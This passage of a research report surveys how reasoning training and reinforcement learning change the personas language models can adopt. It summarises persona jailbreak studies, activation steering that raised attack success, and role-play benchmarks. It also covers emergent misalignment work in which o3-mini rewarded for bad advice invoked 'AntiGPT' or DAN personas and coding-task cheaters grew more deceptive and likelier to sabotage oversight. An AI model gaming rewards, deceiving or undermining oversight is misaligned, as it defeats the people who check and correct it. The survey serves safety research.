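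Li and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning in an exploratory analysis. The safer of the two reasoning models recalled rules and corrected itself more often, and this seemed to matter more than the length of its reasoning. The finding agrees with the earlier evidence that reasoning helps when a model uses it to check a request.

Their oddest result came from a persona that is both conscientious and agreeable. When they described it to Llama-3.1-8B in words, the attack success rate was 3.8%. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the same two traits, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any persona on that model. The distilled R1 model showed the same reversal. In Llama, the internal direction for conscientiousness points away from refusal. A persona's description therefore doesn't reliably predict what the matching internal change will do, and a model can be jailbroken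 without taking on a villainous persona.

Results for OpenAI's models are similar to Li and colleagues' averages, with one exception. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) compares three chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) with five o-series reasoning models. An attack based on a fictional scene was mostly ineffective on the o-series, though it was the weakest of the four attacks on the chat models too. Attacks aimed at the chain of thought succeeded on all five reasoning models.

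The exception was o1-mini, which tended to fulfil harmful fictional requests that the chat models suppressed. The paper attributes this to imperfect reasoning in an early model. The behaviour may not involve a change of character, because an assistant can agree to write a harmful story and remain an assistant throughout. In that case, the attack would be a form of persuasion that uses fiction as an excuse.

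Role-play was also one of the writing styles that most often led R1 to unsafe answers in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but technical wording, which assigns no character, had a large effect too. The study has no results for V3, so it can't show whether reasoning training made R1 more sensitive to role-play. R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, though OpenAI's detection of policy violations may have protected o3-mini.

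### Persona attacks before and after reinforcement learning

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes closer by using five persona attacks to test chat models before and after RL. The models were trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. One version of the training rewarded only the game's payoff. Like the reward in outcome-based RL, the payoff depends only on a computed result and has no moral component, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Two other versions added a moral reward, either for the action or for the reasoning behind it.

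Singh then gave the models 30 moral dilemmas with four options each and scored their choices from 0 to 1, where higher means less ethical. The results for Gemma-2-27B were:

| Reward | Score with no attack | Score as a fictional character | Average rise over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.048 | 0.265 | 0.162 |
| Game payoff only | 0.046 | 0.275 | 0.153 |
| Payoff and moral actions | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.032 |
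| Payoff and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

RL on the payoff alone barely changed the average effect of the attacks, while adding a moral reward cut it by about 80%. In a larger test with 205 dilemmas, Singh replaced the moral-reasoning reward with random numbers but kept the same exposure to attacks during training. The attacks then caused an average rise of 0.168, compared with 0.175 without RL and 0.030 with the moral-reasoning reward, so the improvement came from the content of the reward rather than from RL itself.

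This fits the earlier finding that what the training rewards matters more than whether a developer uses RL, but it is weak evidence that outcome-based RL does not change a model's persona range. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so it had little to learn from the game. Payoff-only training barely changed its accuracy on a separate ethics test, from 78.0% to 77.5%. A long training run on mathematics and code changes a model far more. Training with the moral rewards lowered accuracy on the same test to 66.5%.

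Singh's measure suits the persona question better than ASR in one respect: it captures whether a model playing a ruthless courtier makes the ruthless choice, even if that choice gives no one dangerous information. After training with a moral reward, a generic fictional character had little effect on Gemma's choices (scores of about 0.05), but named characters from *Game of Thrones* still raised the score to between 0.13 and 0.18. Without that training, generic and named characters worked about equally well. Singh suggests that a name gives the model a stronger identity to maintain. Safety training may therefore stop models from adopting vaguely described characters well before it stops them from adopting famous ones.

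The range of personas a model can play also depends on how long it stays in character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. As the conversation went on, their refusal rate rose towards the rate without a persona. A single-answer test can therefore count an attack as successful even though the model would soon have dropped the character.

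## Role-play tests and internal measurements of personas

Jailbreak tests don't detect a character that never gives forbidden help, however well the model plays it. Role-play benchmarks score how well a model plays a character, and some researchers look for personas in a model's internal activity. On the benchmarks, reasoning models seem slightly worse than chat models at staying in character in ordinary roles, and about as good at playing villains. The main studies of internal activity do not compare a model before and after outcome-based RL.

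### Familiar characters

In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Many of the characters are harmless, such as Harry Potter, so a model is unlikely to score low because it is unwilling to play them. They conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play, but their detailed results are more mixed.

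They did not test V3, so R1 has no chat counterpart. The best comparison is between R1-70B and its predecessor, Llama 3.3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, can also be compared with a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. Each score in the table is an average over the parts of a benchmark, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ preview |
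|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Recognizing a character's motives | 65.2 | 51.9 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| SocialBench | Knowledge, style, preferences and memory | 85.8 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| CharacterEval | Quality of replies, rated by a reward model | 2.90 | 2.63 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| InCharacter | Personality shown in an interview | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| HPD | Word overlap with reference replies | 15.8 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 7.0 |
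| RoleBench | Word overlap with reference answers | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 12.7 |

R1-70B is much worse than Llama 3.3 at recognizing motives but better on SocialBench, which doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' claim that distilled models play roles worse than their originals. QwQ falls far behind only on the two benchmarks that count shared words. A model can lose points on those benchmarks by writing long answers or leaving some of its reasoning in them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it plays a character.

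CharacterEval's consistency rating is the most relevant single measure. It falls from 3.43 for Llama 3.3 to 3.12 for R1-70B, and from 3.46 for the Qwen chat model to 3.31 for QwQ. Both differences suggest that the reasoning models are slightly worse at role-play.

R1's own scores are low, but they look unreliable. On English multiple-choice questions about what a character knows, R1 scored 47%, while the distilled R1-70B scored 97%. On all ten parts of SocialBench, R1 also scored within six points of both o1-mini and GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason first. Three such different models would probably not have such similar strengths and weaknesses, so a fault in collecting or scoring the answers seems more likely.

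Feng and colleagues also tested 17 chat models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. In cases where it hurt Qwen2.5-7B's performance, they found that the model divided its attention between reasoning and acting, and that its replies became more formal and structured. These problems made the model worse at playing the part, but they do not suggest that it was unwilling to.

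*R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to adopt personas, distinguishes which persona a model adopts (*persona selection*) from what the model does as that persona (*persona realization*), as the earlier formula for the ASR does. This distinction helps separate unwillingness from inability. A model that is unwilling to play a villain rarely selects one, while a model that is unable to play one selects the villain but writes the part badly. Only the first case means that a prompt can't get the model to adopt the villain persona, although a model that writes the part badly enough isn't sustaining the persona either.

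*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) provides the evidence closest to outcome-based RL. It reports that models trained with checkable rewards perform tasks more consistently across prompted personas, but can stay in character less faithfully. One of its tests compared how well models kept a persona while solving the same mathematics problems. The paper suggests this happens because rewarding results favors a standard way of solving problems over persona-specific cues.

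That gives some support to the narrowing hypothesis. But part of the evidence compares Gemma 3, which was trained with some checkable rewards, with Llama 3, which was trained with none. The two families also differ in many other ways. In addition, a character's voice may fade during a calculation and return in conversation.

### Villains

Villains are a harder test, because safety training gives a model a reason to hold back. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, assembled 800 characters from works of fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A language model then listed everything out of character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score is

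$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ the worst single one and $T$ the number of turns the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 2, scores $5 - 2.5 - 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7$.

| | Moral paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Seven switchable models, thinking off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
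| Same seven, thinking on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Thinking made almost no difference to the scores. With thinking on, villain scores rose for three of the seven models and fell for four. Egoist scores fell slightly, mostly because of one model, Alibaba's qwen3-max.

The reasoning models played villains no worse than their chat counterparts. R1 scored 2.62 and V3 scored 2.41, while o3 scored 2.70 and a chat version of GPT-4o scored 2.65. If reasoning training had made it much harder to leave the assistant persona, the reasoning models should have scored lower. But one or two extra turns of dialogue would raise R1's score by about as much as its advantage over V3, so that advantage is weak evidence for a wider range of personas.

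Yi and colleagues attribute the models' generally poor portrayals of villains to safety training. Models lost the most points on traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and Anthropic's Claude models, known for strong safety training, ranked much lower at playing villains than as general chatbots. The actor framing was meant to rule out refusals, but it can't establish why a model that accepts the role plays it badly.

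Some of their results suggest instead that models may simply find complicated characters difficult to play. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the manipulation with a shouting match and physical threats. A model avoiding harmful content would not obviously prefer threats to scheming, though Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage deceptive language more than aggression. Loyal villains also lost more points than cruel ones (3.74 against 3.33), although nothing in safety training discourages loyalty.

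Comparing the model with a version that had no safety training would help settle this. If that version played villains much better, the ordinary model could probably have played them better than it did.

### A direction that tracks the assistant

Internal measurements can show a persona shift that a judge reading the text might miss. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models can play. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in role.

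For each role that the model played well enough, they averaged its activations, the numbers inside the network, over the tokens of its answers. That gives one vector $\bar h_k$ for each role $k$. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to get $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$. The assistant axis is the difference between the assistant's vector and the average of the $K$ fully played roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar h_k$$

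Projecting the model's current activations onto $v$ shows how assistant-like the model is. The axis lies close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, so inside the models these characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

Lu and colleagues changed the models' activations to test whether the axis affects behavior. Chat models prompted to act as an economist or a debugger normally do the job while still describing themselves as AI. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen3-32B said it was an economist born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the assistant end made persona jailbreaks less successful. Keeping the activations above a minimum on the axis cut harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

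The axis measures distance from the assistant, which isn't the same as persona range. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A model could also have a very assistant-like default persona and still move far from it when prompted. Measuring the range would require testing how widely the role vectors spread and how strong a prompt must be to reach them.

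Lu and colleagues' conversations give some evidence on whether models sustain a persona. Models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, and drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and in half of the samples it then refused to help obtain a fake passport.

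The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, all of which Lu and colleagues describe as lacking reasoning training. That is doubtful for Qwen3-32B, which has a thinking mode that they switched off. If its training included outcome-based RL, the main axis survived, since the order of the roles along it correlates above 0.92 between every pair of the three models. But without a measurement from before that training, there is no way to tell whether the roles moved closer together or the default became more assistant-like. Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this because its developers published versions from each training stage.

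### When the reward favors bad answers

RL can change which persona a model expresses by default. The clearest cases involve *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Most experiments produce it with SFT, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also produced it with RL in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

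OpenAI trained copies of o3-mini to write code or to give advice on health, law or car maintenance. A language model graded the answers, rewarding inaccurate ones in some runs and accurate ones in others. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers began to give malicious or unethical responses to questions outside the training topic.

Their chains of thought changed as well. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on bad answers, models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or DAN, the persona from the jailbreak. Models rewarded for accurate advice mentioned such personas on far fewer prompts. The shift therefore came from which answers were rewarded rather than from RL itself, although the grader was a language model, not a program checking results.

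After RL, a version of o3-mini trained without safety data became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training made no clear difference when GPT-4o was trained with SFT. OpenAI suggests that the starting model matters more in RL because RL reinforces the model's own answers.

OpenAI took its internal measurements on GPT-4o after SFT, not on o3-mini after RL. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a network's activations into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most in the misaligned models and tested each by adding it to GPT-4o's activations. Ten had a particularly strong effect. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature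 made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

Other researchers have since found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that harmful fine-tuning also suppressed features tied to the assistant's identity. They traced the influential features back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

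A reward for correct results can cause a milder shift if the model finds a way to cheat. OpenAI also trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. They became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature became more active, but they scored 0% on the main test for misalignment. So a faulty check on code could change a model's character somewhat without making it obviously malicious. A reliable check on mathematics would not reward cheating.

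All of these results concern the default persona, which may change without changing the range of personas a model can play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes between the assistant shifting towards harmful characters and the model losing the ability to keep characters apart. It proposes separating the two by training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the base model's answers to questionnaires under many different personas. If the assistant still became harmful, that would show that the default persona can change while the other personas stay intact.

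After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, OpenAI brought the misalignment close to zero by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. This quick recovery also suggests that the original assistant persona was still available.

### Several voices in one chain of thought

Outcome-based RL may also affect how many characters a model simulates at once. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models work through problems by simulating a conversation between different voices.

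Researchers gave 8,262 problems to later versions of R1 and V3, and to QwQ-32B and a Qwen2.5 chat model. They then used a language model to look for conversational behavior in the reasoning. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to include a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective.

The judge also estimated how many voices each piece of reasoning contained and gave each voice a personality profile. In one chemistry problem, it found five voices in R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. R1's voices differed from one another more than V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness. QwQ differed from the Qwen chat model in the same ways.

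Kim and colleagues then tested the effect of RL more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also began to question itself and contrast competing ideas more often, though the reward did not depend on either behavior. By step 120, the judge found two personas, a methodical problem-solver and a more exploratory one.

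The conversational style seems to help with the task. Kim and colleagues found a feature in a distilled R1 model that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised the model's accuracy on the arithmetic game from 27.1% to 54.8%. In a separate experiment, models first trained on dialogues improved faster during RL than models first trained on monologues about the same problems.

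It is much less clear that the voices are personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, including traits, style and above all consistent values. By that standard, a sceptic's three sentences in a chemistry problem are not enough to establish a persona. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the same sceptic returns in other problems or would make different moral choices from the other voices. The voices could also belong to one persona, since a single careful person thinking aloud raises doubts, changes approach and argues with herself.

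The validation of the judge doesn't settle this, because every transcript in it had at least two speakers. The transcripts were of real debates with the speakers' names removed, and the judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). A better control would test whether the judge also finds several people in one person's notes on a hard problem.

Kim and colleagues also point to the model's use of "we", which R1-Zero used too, but mathematicians commonly write "we" when working alone. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

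Under this report's definition of persona range, the voices are best treated as parts of the assistant's way of working until someone shows that they have lasting dispositions of their own. Because they arise without a prompt asking for them, they aren't evidence that a user could bring out and sustain more characters. The reduced variation in conscientiousness fits the narrowing hypothesis a little, because it suggests that training rewards diligence in every voice.

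### Selecting a persona or building an agent

These findings fit two different accounts of what training does. In one, further training selects and refines a character the model learned from its pre-training text. In the other, long RL can build an agent that no such character describes well.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the first account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, given that it would answer the prompt that way. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the assistant more like that person.

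This explains why training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request shows only that the character follows instructions.

The best argument that RL selects an existing character rather than creating a new one is that a reward is a single number per answer. That seems too little information to specify a new character but enough to make an existing one more likely. The o3-mini models fit this well, since rewarding them for bad advice brought out characters they could name. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also identified the relevant persona directions inside the network before any harmful training, so that training could not have created them.

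One reply is that these experiments made it easy for training to select an existing character. Villains and sarcastic advisers are common in fiction, so a model rewarded for bad advice has many to draw on. It's harder to say which character thousands of training steps on difficult mathematics would select. The measurements may also be biased toward the selection account, because OpenAI trained its sparse autoencoder on pre-training text and so describes changes in terms of what the model learned from that text. OpenAI notes that longer training might require other methods.

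The argument for the second account is that RL's changes accumulate. RL can only reinforce what the model already produces, but each round starts from the model produced by the previous round. After thousands of rounds, the behavior could be far from anything in the original training text, because the reward depends on results and not on whether any character would act that way. R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English may be an early sign of this.

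Marks and colleagues accept that behavior very unlike that of any real or fictional character would count against their model. They are unsure how complete the model is, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and only plays the part of the assistant. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the simulated character has goals.

A defender of selection can reply that odd language is a superficial change. Bilingual people mix languages too, and R1-Zero's reasoning still addressed the problem it was given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a base model for correct answers made its reasoning more like a human conversation. However, that model was trained for only 250 steps on a simple game, so the result is weak evidence of what happens after 10,000 steps on hard problems.

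The two accounts differ in what a good role-play score would mean. If training selects personas, a model that convincingly plays a ruthless character should also make that character's decisions. If long RL has built a separate agent, the model might speak as any character while making much the same decisions. *PerMix-RLVR* found that task results vary less across personas after RL. That would fit the second account, but also, equally well, an assistant with strong habits that shows through every role. A better test would have a heavily trained model play characters with conflicting values in tasks where those values call for different actions.
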